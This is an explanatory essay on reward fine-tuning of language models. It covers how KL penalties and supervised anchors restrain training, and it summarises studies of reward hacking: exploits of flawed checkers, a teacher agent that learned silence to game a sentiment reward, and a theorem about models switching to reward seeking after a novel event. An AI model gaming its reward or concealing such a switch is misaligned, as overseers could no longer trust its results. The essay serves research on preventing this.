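# Where reward pressure acts and where KL penalties and supervised anchors protect in fine-tuning

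## Reward optimization, KL penalties and supervised anchors

In reward fine-tuning, developers take a language model or image generator that has already learned to imitate data, score its outputs, and adjust it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A score rarely captures everything the developers want, so they usually add a second term to the training objective to keep the model near its starting behaviour. That term may be a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a frozen earlier copy, or a supervised anchor, which keeps the model imitating trusted data while it learns from the reward.

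Suppose a model answers a maths problem with a response of 1,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. A program compares the final answer with the correct one and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose also that only token 400 affects the result. There the model writes either "plus" or "minus", and only "minus" leads to the right answer. Reward training raises the probability of "minus" from 0.1 to 0.9 and changes nothing else about the model. Its success rate rises from 10 to 90 percent, yet its average divergence from the original model is only 0.0018 nats per token (the unit is explained below), which looks like almost no change.

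The change is welcome here, but checking programs have flaws, and the decisive token could equally begin a trick that fools the checker. The average would be the same in both cases. So it matters where in a model the reward acts, where the penalty or anchor acts, and whether an anchor that looks adequate overall can fail at the few places that decide the outcome.

### From one score to a thousand choices

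Given the prompt and the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts this in reinforcement learning terms, where the text so far is the state and the next token is the action.

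Entropy measures how uncertain the model is at one of these steps. Writing π(v | s) for the probability of token v after the text s, it is

H(s) = −Σᵥ π(v | s) log π(v | s).

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability, 0.69 when two tokens split it evenly, and 0.33 when "plus" has a probability of 0.9 and "minus" 0.1.

The reward usually arrives once, after the last token. It may come from a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings, or from a program that checks the answer, in which case the method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Training then has to turn a single number into changes at a thousand choices. It starts by computing an advantage: how much better a response or token choice scored than the model's average in the same situation. The policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for the model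 in training) then combines advantages with probabilities:

∇J = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ) ].

J is the expected reward, yₜ is the token chosen at step t, sₜ is the prompt and the text before yₜ, and Aₜ is the advantage. Moving the model's weights in the direction ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ) makes the chosen token more likely. The update moves them in that direction when the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative.

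Many current methods do not estimate how much each token contributed to the reward. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model generates several responses to one prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, according to the documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*. If one response in ten is right and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the right response has an advantage of 3 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.33. Every token in the right response gets the same advantage of 3, even if only one of its 1,000 tokens made it right.

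The resulting gradients still differ greatly from token to token. The push on a chosen token's logit, the raw score from which the model computes its probability, equals the advantage times one minus that probability. For "minus", at probability 0.1, the push is 2.7, while for a token at probability 0.999 it is 0.003. Uncertain choices that don't affect correctness also get large pushes in any single update. Over many samples, the pushes at token 400 add up, while those on irrelevant tokens cancel because these tokens appear as often in wrong responses as in right ones.

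### The KL penalty

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) ).

KL divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. At token 400, with the trained model as P and the original as Q, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.98 − 0.22 = 1.76 nats. It is zero at every other token, so the average over 1,000 tokens is 0.0018 nats.

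The KL divergence depends on the order of P and Q. If the original model gives a token a probability of 0.001 and training raises it to 0.5, the divergence is 2.76 nats with the trained model first and 0.69 with the original first. Reward fine-tuning normally puts the trained model first, so the penalty is large when training favours tokens to which the original model gave very low probabilities.

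Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this divergence to hold OpenAI's GPT-2 near its starting point while they trained it on human judgments. The objective they maximized is still the standard one:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy usually taken from before reward training. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from π_ref. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve some randomness in the model's choices and to keep the model in the range of text where the reward model's scores are still valid. In their style tasks, where the human raters judged only style, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

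The divergence in this formula is between distributions over whole responses, but it splits exactly into tokens. Since the probability of a response is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and the expected log-ratio between the two models is a sum of expected log-ratios at each step. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, state the identity as

KL( π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x) ) = E[ Σₜ KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ π_ref(· | sₜ) ) ],

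with the expectation over responses that the trained model itself writes. The left side is the total divergence. Each term on the right is a local shift, the divergence at one token position. A trainer can therefore subtract one penalty from the final reward or a small penalty at each token, and if later tokens count as much as earlier ones, the two objectives are the same.

This is a strong point in the penalty's favour. Nothing in the objective dilutes a change because it sits in a long response: the shift at token 400 costs β × 1.76 whether 999 or 9,999 unchanged tokens surround it. The model that maximizes the objective exactly also has a known form. As Lambert derives, it is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), and the results rescaled to add up to one:

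π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) does the rescaling. In the running example, β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of "minus" by e², about 7.4, and the best probability for it is 0.45. Lower β to 0.23 and the best probability is 0.9. So the flip at token 400 need not be a failure of the penalty. At that price, an exact optimizer would buy it, because 80 points of success are worth more than the 0.40 that the shift costs. Real training only approximates this optimum, working from sampled estimates of the divergence.

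The KL penalty was still the most popular regularizer in training on human feedback as of 2026, according to Lambert, although many recipes for reasoning models and agents now leave it out.

### Supervised anchors

A KL penalty compares the two models on text that the trained model writes in response to the training prompts. A supervised anchor works on other text altogether. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), gives the classic version. The team found that reward training made the model worse at several public language benchmarks, and to repair this they mixed in some of the original pretraining. In general form, the addition to the objective is

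γ E[ log π(z) ], with z drawn from a trusted dataset D.

The supervised anchor rewards the model for giving high probability to documents in D, and γ sets its weight. With its sign reversed, the anchor is the ordinary imitation loss of supervised fine-tuning, summed over the tokens of each document. InstructGPT used both a KL penalty at each token of the model's responses and a supervised anchor on pretraining text.

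Lambert shows that minimizing an imitation loss is equivalent to minimizing a KL divergence with the data first and the model second. That direction penalizes the model for assigning low probability to anything that appears in the data, so the anchor directly protects only what the data covers. If D contains no worked maths problems, the anchor doesn't directly constrain the choice between "plus" and "minus", and can protect it only through weights that the maths shares with other text.

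### What an average leaves out

Developers generally adjust these terms using a few averages. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes set a target for the divergence and let a controller adjust β during training, raising it by up to 2 percent per update when the divergence was too high and lowering it when it was too low. In one experiment the target was 8 nats for continuations of 24 tokens. The controller used one divergence measurement to set a single β for every token. Hugging Face's trainer logs the average entropy. It also logs the average KL over the generated responses, but only when β is above zero, which is not the default. In *Lecture 10* of his course, Lambert notes that practitioners watch the KL curve and that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

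The average KL per token is good enough for catching a broken model, but it can't show where a change occurred. The 0.0018 nats per token in the running example could equally come from a thousand even choices between synonyms, each shifted from 50 to 53 percent, with no effect on whether the answer is right. Average entropy is even less informative. The two probabilities at token 400 swapped, so the entropy there is 0.33 both before and after, and the average entropy curve stays flat while the success rate rises ninefold.

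Averaging over responses can also hide a large local shift. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no function of the total divergence can bound the largest local shift. Their proof uses two models that differ by one nat in a single situation and agree everywhere else. If that situation comes up with probability p, the total divergence is p, which can be arbitrarily small while the local shift stays at one nat.

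### Three meanings of "where reward pushes hardest"

"Where reward acts" can refer to the size of the reward gradient, the local shift left after training, or the effect of that shift on the outcome. These can be largest at quite different tokens, and much of the apparent disagreement about where reward acts comes from measuring one and drawing conclusions about another.

Reward pressure at a token is the size of the reward gradient there, meaning the part of the update that comes from the reward. This pressure can be low even when the token determines whether the output succeeds. When one of two options always succeeds and the other always fails, the average push on the winning option's logit is p(1 − p), where p is its current probability. At p = 0.1, the push is 0.09. If the winning option is "minus" and the model writes it only once in a thousand times, the push is about 0.001, or ninety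 times weaker.

Reward pressure can also be high at a harmless or even harmful token. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes an experiment on one GPT-4o solution to a maths problem, in which researchers sampled 529 fresh completions after each token to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. That chance began at 0.31. It jumped after the token "negative", which itself had a probability of 0.31, and fell after a later token, "(a)", which had a probability of only 0.12. Many other tokens were less probable than "negative" and hardly mattered. If a developer used the whole solution as a good example in preference training, which raises the probability of better responses relative to worse ones, the harmful "(a)" would get a strong push upwards because it was improbable.

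A local shift is the net change after many updates, once the noise has cancelled out and the KL penalty has pulled the model back. It can also be large without consequence. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their answers with each of the twenty most likely first tokens in turn. Across nine pairings of model and dataset, the top token was between a thousand and ten million times as probable as the twentieth, but accuracy differed by at most 6.3 percentage points. Training could presumably move a lot of probability among such openings and barely change how often the model is right.

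*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) measures local shifts by running the original and the reward-trained model over the same text and comparing their next-token probabilities. Learning how such shifts affect the outcome requires an intervention, so a separate experiment replaces some of one model's tokens with the other model's choices as it writes, then checks whether the final answers get better or worse.

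The same three measurements make sense at different scales. In text, the finest scale is the individual token, and a coarser one is the part of the response, such as the opening words, the reasoning in the middle or the final answer. A change in behaviour also involves particular layers and weights, and some anchors apply directly to those. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the usual KL penalty is computed only on data from the current task while forgetting happens on earlier ones, and they restrain a sparse selection of weights instead. Image generators turn random noise into a picture over a series of denoising steps rather than predicting tokens. The usual anchor for them, described in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), is the squared difference between the directions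 in which the trained and reference models would move the picture at a given step, averaged over the steps.

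## What a small total divergence rules out and what it allows

Total divergence is a much better guide than the average per token because it puts a firm limit on how common a rare behaviour can become during training. The limit depends on how probable the behaviour was under the reference model. It applies to good and bad behaviour alike, so a trained model can have a small total divergence and still do something its developers didn't want.

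### Adding up local shifts

The chain rule splits the total divergence into local shifts. The log-ratio between the two models for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios at its tokens, so we can consider one step t at a time, with the preceding text sₜ held fixed. The local shift at sₜ is the average log-ratio when the next token is drawn from the trained model's distribution π(· | sₜ). Averaging the local shift over the texts that the trained model reaches at step t, and then summing over the steps, gives the total divergence.

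A local shift adds to the total divergence in proportion to how often the trained model reaches that point, so a shift in a situation it never reaches adds nothing. The two models are also compared on the same preceding text. If the trained model produces an unusual token and then continues as the reference model would from there, all of the divergence comes from that token.

Suppose the reference model gives some token a probability of 0.01, and that choosing it raises the reward from 0 to 1. With β = 0.1, the exact optimum multiplies the token's odds by e¹⁰, about 22,026. The odds go from 99 to 1 against to 222 to 1 in favour, a probability of 0.995. The local shift is

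0.9955 × ln(0.9955/0.01) + 0.0045 × ln(0.0045/0.99) = 4.58 − 0.02 = 4.56 nats,

or about 4.6. Over a response of 1,000 tokens that is 0.0046 nats per token. The penalty subtracts 0.1 × 4.56 = 0.46 from the objective while the expected reward goes up by 0.99, so the change is well worth making. The outcome is very sensitive to β. At β = 0.22 the same token would end up near even odds, and at β = 0.5 it would only reach 7 percent.

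### The exact optimum

The formula for the best response distribution, π_ref multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled, has a counterpart at every token. Brown and colleagues write it as

log( π*(v | s) / π_ref(v | s) ) = ( Q(s, v) − V(s) ) / β.

Q(s, v) is the final reward the model can expect after adding token v to text s, minus the KL penalties on the tokens still to come. V(s) = β log Σᵥ π_ref(v | s) exp( Q(s, v)/β ) is a kind of average of Q over the possible next tokens, weighted towards the highest values. The soft advantage is Q − V. In the example, Q is 1 for the rare token and 0 for the others, and V is 0.54. The log-ratio for the rare token is its soft advantage divided by β, or 0.46/0.1 = 4.6, as before.

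The strongest argument for the KL penalty is that an exact optimizer departs from the reference model only where the choice of token affects the reward. Where the choice makes no difference, every option has the same Q, V equals that common value, and the shift is zero, however many such tokens there are. Where the choice matters, the log-ratio is the soft advantage, Q − V, divided by β, so every departure is justified by its effect on the reward. On this account, the worry about averages looks misplaced, because the objective contains the sum of the per-token divergences, not their average.

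If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then Q and V do too, and this also caps how much probabilities can rise: no token or response can become more than e^(1/β) times as probable as it was under the reference model. At β = 0.1, a response with a reference probability of one in a billion cannot end up above about one in 45,000. A trick that the reference model performs once in a million responses, and that alone earns the full reward, ends up at about 2 percent. The cap loosens quickly as β falls. At β = 0.05, the optimum for the same trick is 99.8 percent.

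*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) lists the conditions this result depends on: β is above zero, the reward has an upper bound, and the reference model gives some probability to everything the trained model might write. The upper bound matters a good deal for reward models. The result also describes an exact optimizer, but the penalty gradients that practical trainers compute can differ from the exact ones.

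### The least an event can cost

A related limit holds for any trained model at all, optimal or not. Pick some event E that either happens in a response or doesn't, such as "the code deletes the tests". Let q be its probability under the reference model and p its probability under the trained one. The chain rule works for any way of revealing a response in stages, so reveal first whether E happened and then which response it was. The second stage can only add divergence, which leaves

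KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ).

As p approaches 1, the right side approaches ln(1/q). Making a one-in-a-million event nearly certain therefore requires a total divergence of at least about 13.8 nats, which is ln(1,000,000), whichever tokens produce the event. The bound is exact because a model can attain it by raising the probability of E to p while keeping the reference model's proportions among the responses with E and among those without it.

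The table gives these minimum divergences in nats. Its last column gives the β at which the event has probability 1/2 under the exact optimum, assuming the reward is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise.

| Reference probability | Cost of raising it to 1% | Cost of raising it to 50% | Cost of near certainty | Break-even β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | – | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 100 | – | 1.6 | 4.6 | 0.22 |
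| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 6.2 | 13.8 | 0.07 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.15 | 9.7 | 20.7 | 0.05 |

The KL divergence needed to make an event certain grows with the logarithm of its rarity. A one-in-a-billion event needs only nine times as much as a one-in-ten event, though it is a hundred million times rarer. Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 8 nats in one of their experiments. That is enough to make something the reference model did once in 3,000 responses certain, or to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 63 percent.

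The second column is more worrying. Developers would notice a model that misbehaves in half its responses, but they might miss one that misbehaves in 1 percent. Raising the rate of a behaviour ten-thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a hundred, requires a total divergence of only 0.08 nats. If a behaviour is serious enough to matter at 1 percent, a small total divergence offers little protection against it. A small per-token average offers even less, because 0.08 nats spread over 1,000 tokens is 0.00008 nats per token.

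The bound protects well against behaviour that is extremely rare under the reference model and must become common to do harm, but poorly when the reference model already does the wrong thing occasionally. It also does not depend on whether the reward is correct. If the checker has a flaw, the exact optimum shifts probability towards responses that exploit the flaw by the same rule as towards correct ones.

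### A reference model that cannot rule things out

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that really bad behaviour may not be extremely rare under the reference model in unfamiliar situations, where developers most need it to be, even though the people whose text the model learned from would hardly ever behave that way.

Imitation training makes KL(people ‖ imitator) small, which means that the imitator gives reasonable probability to whatever people do. It doesn't ensure that the imitator gives tiny probability to what people would never do. Suppose an imitator matches a trusted person except that it gives 1 percent probability to an action the person never performs. KL(person ‖ imitator) is then only about 0.01 nats. A reward-trained model that behaves exactly like the imitator, and so performs the action 1 percent of the time, has zero KL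 divergence from the imitator, but KL(model ‖ person) is infinite.

Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that predicts people's behaviour by considering every possible computer program and giving shorter ones more weight. For each program that has predicted the people well, there is a slightly longer one that makes identical predictions until something happens that has never happened before, then switches to pursuing reward. Both programs fit the past data equally well, so the imitator has to give the longer one some probability. How much depends only on the length of the extra instructions, which need to specify the reward, the new event and how close to the maximum reward to aim. A model trained on reward can then wait for a new event that is simple to describe and switch to near-optimal reward seeking. Its total divergence from the imitator, in bits, is at most the length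 of those instructions plus a small constant.

That divergence doesn't depend on how long the model continues afterwards, and it barely depends on the amount of training data. More data leaves fewer simple events that would count as new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

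No one can build the ideal imitator, so the team also ran an experiment with a real language model, the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral served as both the student and the reference model. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Episodes lasted 256 tokens.

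The researchers first tried a constant penalty per token but could not find a good setting. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty strong enough to restrain it kept it from learning anything. They replaced the penalty with a hard limit on the agent's total divergence over an episode. The limit was 20 nats in three runs and 10 nats in four, one of which the team discarded because the agent had learned too little.

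With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and the two sides can exchange a great many empty messages in 256 tokens. Nearly all the divergence came at the start, because after a few silent turns Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added almost none. The agent also changed from double to single line spacing to fit in more rewards, which again added divergence basically only once. A limit of 10 nats was too small for the change of spacing or for guaranteed silence, but the agent used most of it to move toward silence and partly succeeded. GPT-3.5-turbo, comparing pairs of transcripts, preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 85 percent of cases and to the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent.

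Longer conversations did not reduce the proportion of empty replies, even though a fixed total budget allows less divergence per token in a longer episode. The proportion stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues advise practitioners to consider the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

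The event bound held throughout. With a budget of 10 nats, training can make a behaviour certain only if the reference model already shows it in at least one in e¹⁰, or about 22,000, episodes. The assumption that the reference model is as unlikely as a person to behave this way was wrong. The team finds it implausible that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". They did not count any conversations, but their judgement is hard to disagree with.

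The experiment only partly supports the theorem. It shows that a model can, with little KL divergence, steer its reference model into a simple, repetitive pattern that few people would follow. The theorem also requires reward-maximizing behaviour to be simple in general, which the experiment doesn't show, as the paper acknowledges. Silence is also an especially easy pattern for a base model to continue.

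Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model rather than a different measure of divergence. They prove that under a limit on total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event), only reward-maximizing actions gain probability, even when the reference model perfectly copies a trusted person. Their cautious model gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible explanations of the data gives, and the remaining probability is its chance of asking a human for help. With high probability, a model kept close to this reference is at least as close to the trusted person. But nobody has a practical way to build such a reference model.

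### Rare responses with enormous rewards

With rewards between 0 and 1, an event has to become fairly common before it raises the average reward by much. Reward models usually have no such ceiling, so a response can stay very rare and still dominate the average if its score is high enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes when this defeats a KL penalty. It treats the measured reward as true quality plus an error, and finds that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer.

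A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential. If the chance of a reward above t under the reference model is 1/t³, that model produces rewards above 10,000 once in a trillion responses. Training a model to produce them once in a thousand responses raises the average reward by about 10 or more, and by the event bound the divergence can be as small as 0.02 nats. Larger, rarer rewards can give the same gain with even less divergence. For example, producing rewards above a million once in 100,000 responses requires only 0.0003 nats.

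If the chance of a reward above t is instead e^(−t), the tail is light and the trick stops working. A reward of 10,000 is so improbable that producing it once in a thousand responses requires a divergence of about 10 nats, and targeting an even higher reward doesn't reduce that divergence.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the reward a model can gain at a small divergence depends on the tail of the reward distribution. If the tail is heavy, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero. If error in the reward causes the heavy tail, such a model may be no better than the reference model in true quality. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the tail is light, a small divergence allows only a small gain in reward.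 If the error is also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty makes the expected quality of the optimal model grow without limit.

The heavy-tailed result shows that such models exist, but training won't necessarily produce them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to go wrong when developers cap the divergence or adjust β to hold it at a target. Once the reward is large, the most efficient way to raise it further within the cap is to make the rare exploits more extreme and let ordinary quality decline.

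To see which case applies in practice, the team examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked close to a normal distribution, which has a light tail, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also used an automated attack to search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best sequence it found scored about two points above a typical text, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. Writing that sequence in 1 percent of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

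This favors the penalty, but a light tail helps only if errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are. In their example, the error averages zero at every level of quality but is present only for middling responses. Selecting for very high reward then favors middling responses whose errors happen to raise their reward, so the gain in true quality disappears even though every tail is light. Earlier experiments had also found that true quality fell as optimization against a reward model continued. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to a broadly similar dependence between error and quality, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback works as well as it does.

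Capping the reward removes the heavy-tailed problem in its original form. The divergence needed to reach a high reward then depends on how many of the reference model's responses already score near the maximum. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses "heavy" and "light" in this sense for rewards that cannot exceed 1, with a separate value for each prompt. When near-maximal responses are plentiful, the policy can move to them with little divergence, including to those the reward scores highly by mistake.

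The other option is a stricter divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a rare response that has become a billion times more likely barely registers. A Rényi divergence of order α above 1 averages a power of the ratio before taking the logarithm:

D_α(P ‖ Q) = 1/(α − 1) × log E_P[ (P/Q)^(α−1) ].

In the example above, where the model produced rewards over 10,000 once in a thousand responses, the KL divergence was 0.02 nats, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 was 13.8. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that capping the Rényi divergence limits how far the reward can rise for a broad class of heavy tails. In the paper's experiments, both with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks that inserted high-scoring tokens, higher-order penalties kept extreme rewards down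 better than KL did. The measured reward also tracked the stand-in for true quality more closely.

### Penalizing where a model ends up

The silent teacher incurred one penalty for a change that kept earning rewards. This can happen wherever actions have lasting effects, and it has led some researchers to penalize a different quantity. A policy's occupancy measure is the joint distribution of the situations it reaches and the actions it takes in them. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that a penalty should compare the occupancy measures of the trained and reference policies, and that comparing only their action probabilities can miss the harm.

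In their clearest example, a policy doses insulin for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward reflects the patient's health, but the measured reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy trained on the measured reward gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy. The two policies' action probabilities are similar at any one moment, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

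The chain rule still holds in such a setting, and a large change in where the patient ends up does imply a substantial total divergence. But the total builds up over many steps, while the objective weighs an average penalty per step against an average reward per step. If a small departure permanently raises the measured reward, its average penalty shrinks as the time horizon grows. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the same problem affects a very broad family of penalties on action probabilities. For any such penalty, at any strength, there is some environment in which a policy improves the penalized objective but does worse than the reference policy on the true reward.

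They can offer a guarantee for occupancy measures. Let r be the correlation between measured and true reward over the situations that the reference policy visits, and σ the standard deviation of the measured reward there. The objective is then

J(π) − σ √(1 − r²) × √( χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref) ),

where J is the average measured reward, μ is an occupancy measure and χ² is the average of the probability ratio minus one. Any policy that scores better on this objective than the reference policy does is also better on the true reward. The closer the correlation is to 1, the weaker the penalty needs to be. Like the Rényi divergence of order 2, to which it is directly related, χ² rises steeply when a policy visits places the reference policy hardly ever goes.

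The team compared the penalties in five environments by median true reward. In the chatbot environment, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one supplied the measured reward.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
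| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato-watering grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than its reference. In traffic control, where the measured reward was average speed, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps so that the highway flowed freely. A KL penalty on actions prevented this decline in every environment, but it produced no real improvement over the reference policy in the pandemic and glucose environments. The occupancy penalty improved on the reference in both, and in glucose control it did nearly as well as training on the true reward.

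These figures use the best penalty weight for each method, which someone who cannot see the true reward would have to guess. One version of the idea, a χ² penalty on states alone, barely improved on the reference policy in traffic control. Occupancy is also harder to measure, because the divergence had to be estimated from the output of a second network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

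For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two penalties are equivalent because the situations it gets into are just the texts it has written. The small gain in that row comes from using χ² in place of KL, and it is within the spread between training runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools, where a message or command changes what happens next. Kwa and colleagues point out that switching to occupancy doesn't solve the problem of heavy-tailed rewards as long as the divergence is still KL.

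Two papers from 2026 question how much the occupancy penalty achieves. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider its worst-case guarantee weak. They train against the least favourable true reward that still has correlation r with the measured one. The resulting objective has a similar form, but when the measured reward has a standard deviation of 1, its penalty is 1/r times as strong relative to the reward, which is twice as strong at a correlation of 0.5 and ten times as strong at 0.1. Their method had better worst-case returns than the original in all the environments they tried.

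The other, more basic objection is that a suitable penalty weight may not exist. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested this in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. In each of four small grid worlds, they trained a safe reference policy, a policy that exploits a flaw in the reward, and a good policy that learned from the true reward. They then looked for any weight at which the penalized objective ranks the good policy above both others.

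There may be no penalty weight at which the good policy scores highest. Suppose the reference, good and exploiting policies earn measured rewards of 0, 10 and 20, and the good and exploiting policies are at distances of 2 and 3 from the reference. The good policy beats the reference only if the weight is below 5, and beats the exploiting policy only if the weight is above 10. No weight meets both conditions, so a penalty strong enough to stop the exploit also stops the improvement.

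Opryshko and colleagues ran the test with ten random seeds, two kinds of divergence and two ways of turning the trained networks into policies. In nine of the sixteen combinations, no seed had a workable weight. Every seed had one in only two combinations, both in the same grid world. In the other five, between 30 and 60 percent of seeds did.

The test compared three ready-made policies without training any with the penalty, so a compromise policy might still do better than the reference. It also used a different reference policy from Laidlaw's. That probably matters, since both teams included a version of the tomato-watering task, and the occupancy penalty did very well in one and poorly in the other. A penalty of this kind can separate improvement from exploitation only if the exploit is further from the reference policy than the improvement is, by enough to outweigh the exploit's extra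 reward.

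## The tokens that reward training changes most

A KL penalty can only counter changes that the reward makes, and the reward changes some tokens far more than others. This is partly because the softmax, which turns a model's logits into probabilities, makes updates much larger for improbable tokens than for probable ones.

### Why improbable tokens get the strongest push

If z_v is the logit of token v, the softmax gives it the probability π_v = exp(z_v) / Σᵤ exp(z_u). The log-probability of the chosen token c is then z_c − log Σᵤ exp(z_u). Its derivative is 1 − π_c with respect to the chosen token's own logit and −π_v with respect to any other. The policy gradient multiplies both by the advantage A:

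push on the chosen token's logit = A(1 − π_c),

push on any other token's logit = −A π_v.

With an advantage of 1, a chosen token at probability 0.02 gets a push of 0.98 on its logit, 49 times the push of 0.02 that a chosen token at 0.98 gets. If there are only two options and an update moves each logit by a tenth of its push, the first token's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.024, and the second's rises from 0.98 to 0.98008.

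*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) averages the factor 1 − π_c over the model's own choices, which gives 1 − Σᵥ π_v². This average is 0.5 when two tokens split the probability evenly and 0.04 when they split it 98 to 2. Positions where the model is uncertain therefore tend to get larger gradients.

The logits are only the network's final output, and training changes weights throughout it. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, prove that the same factor also applies to earlier layers. If no layer stretches or shrinks signals without limit, the gradient that one token sends back to any layer lies between two fixed multiples of the advantage times 1 − π. They also measured gradients while training a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open Qwen family on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the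 truth. The gradient over all the weights was roughly proportional to 1 − π.

All tokens share the same weights, so reward pressure on one token also changes the probabilities of others. When Yang and colleagues applied only the gradients from tokens with probabilities below 0.25, the changes closely resembled those from a full update. Tokens above 0.75 moved more under this update than when only their own gradients were applied. After a full update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens above 0.75 with a positive advantage had become more probable, although the reward favoured all of them.

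### How part of a gradient can exceed the whole

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) compares the gradients from different groups of tokens with the full gradient. The norm of the gradient from tokens with probability below 0.2 was 409 percent of the full gradient's norm, compared with 340 percent for high-entropy tokens and 50 percent for tokens with probability above 0.8.

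The gradient from a subset of tokens can be larger than the gradient from all of them, because gradients from different tokens can cancel. Suppose 100 correct responses, each with an advantage of 1, pass through the same position. Ten of them use a token with probability 0.1, and ninety use the alternative, with probability 0.9. The ten push the rare token's logit up by 0.9 each, for a total of 9. The ninety push it down by 0.1 each, also for a total of 9. The full gradient on that logit is therefore zero, but training on only the ten rare choices leaves out the updates that cancel theirs and gives a gradient of 9.

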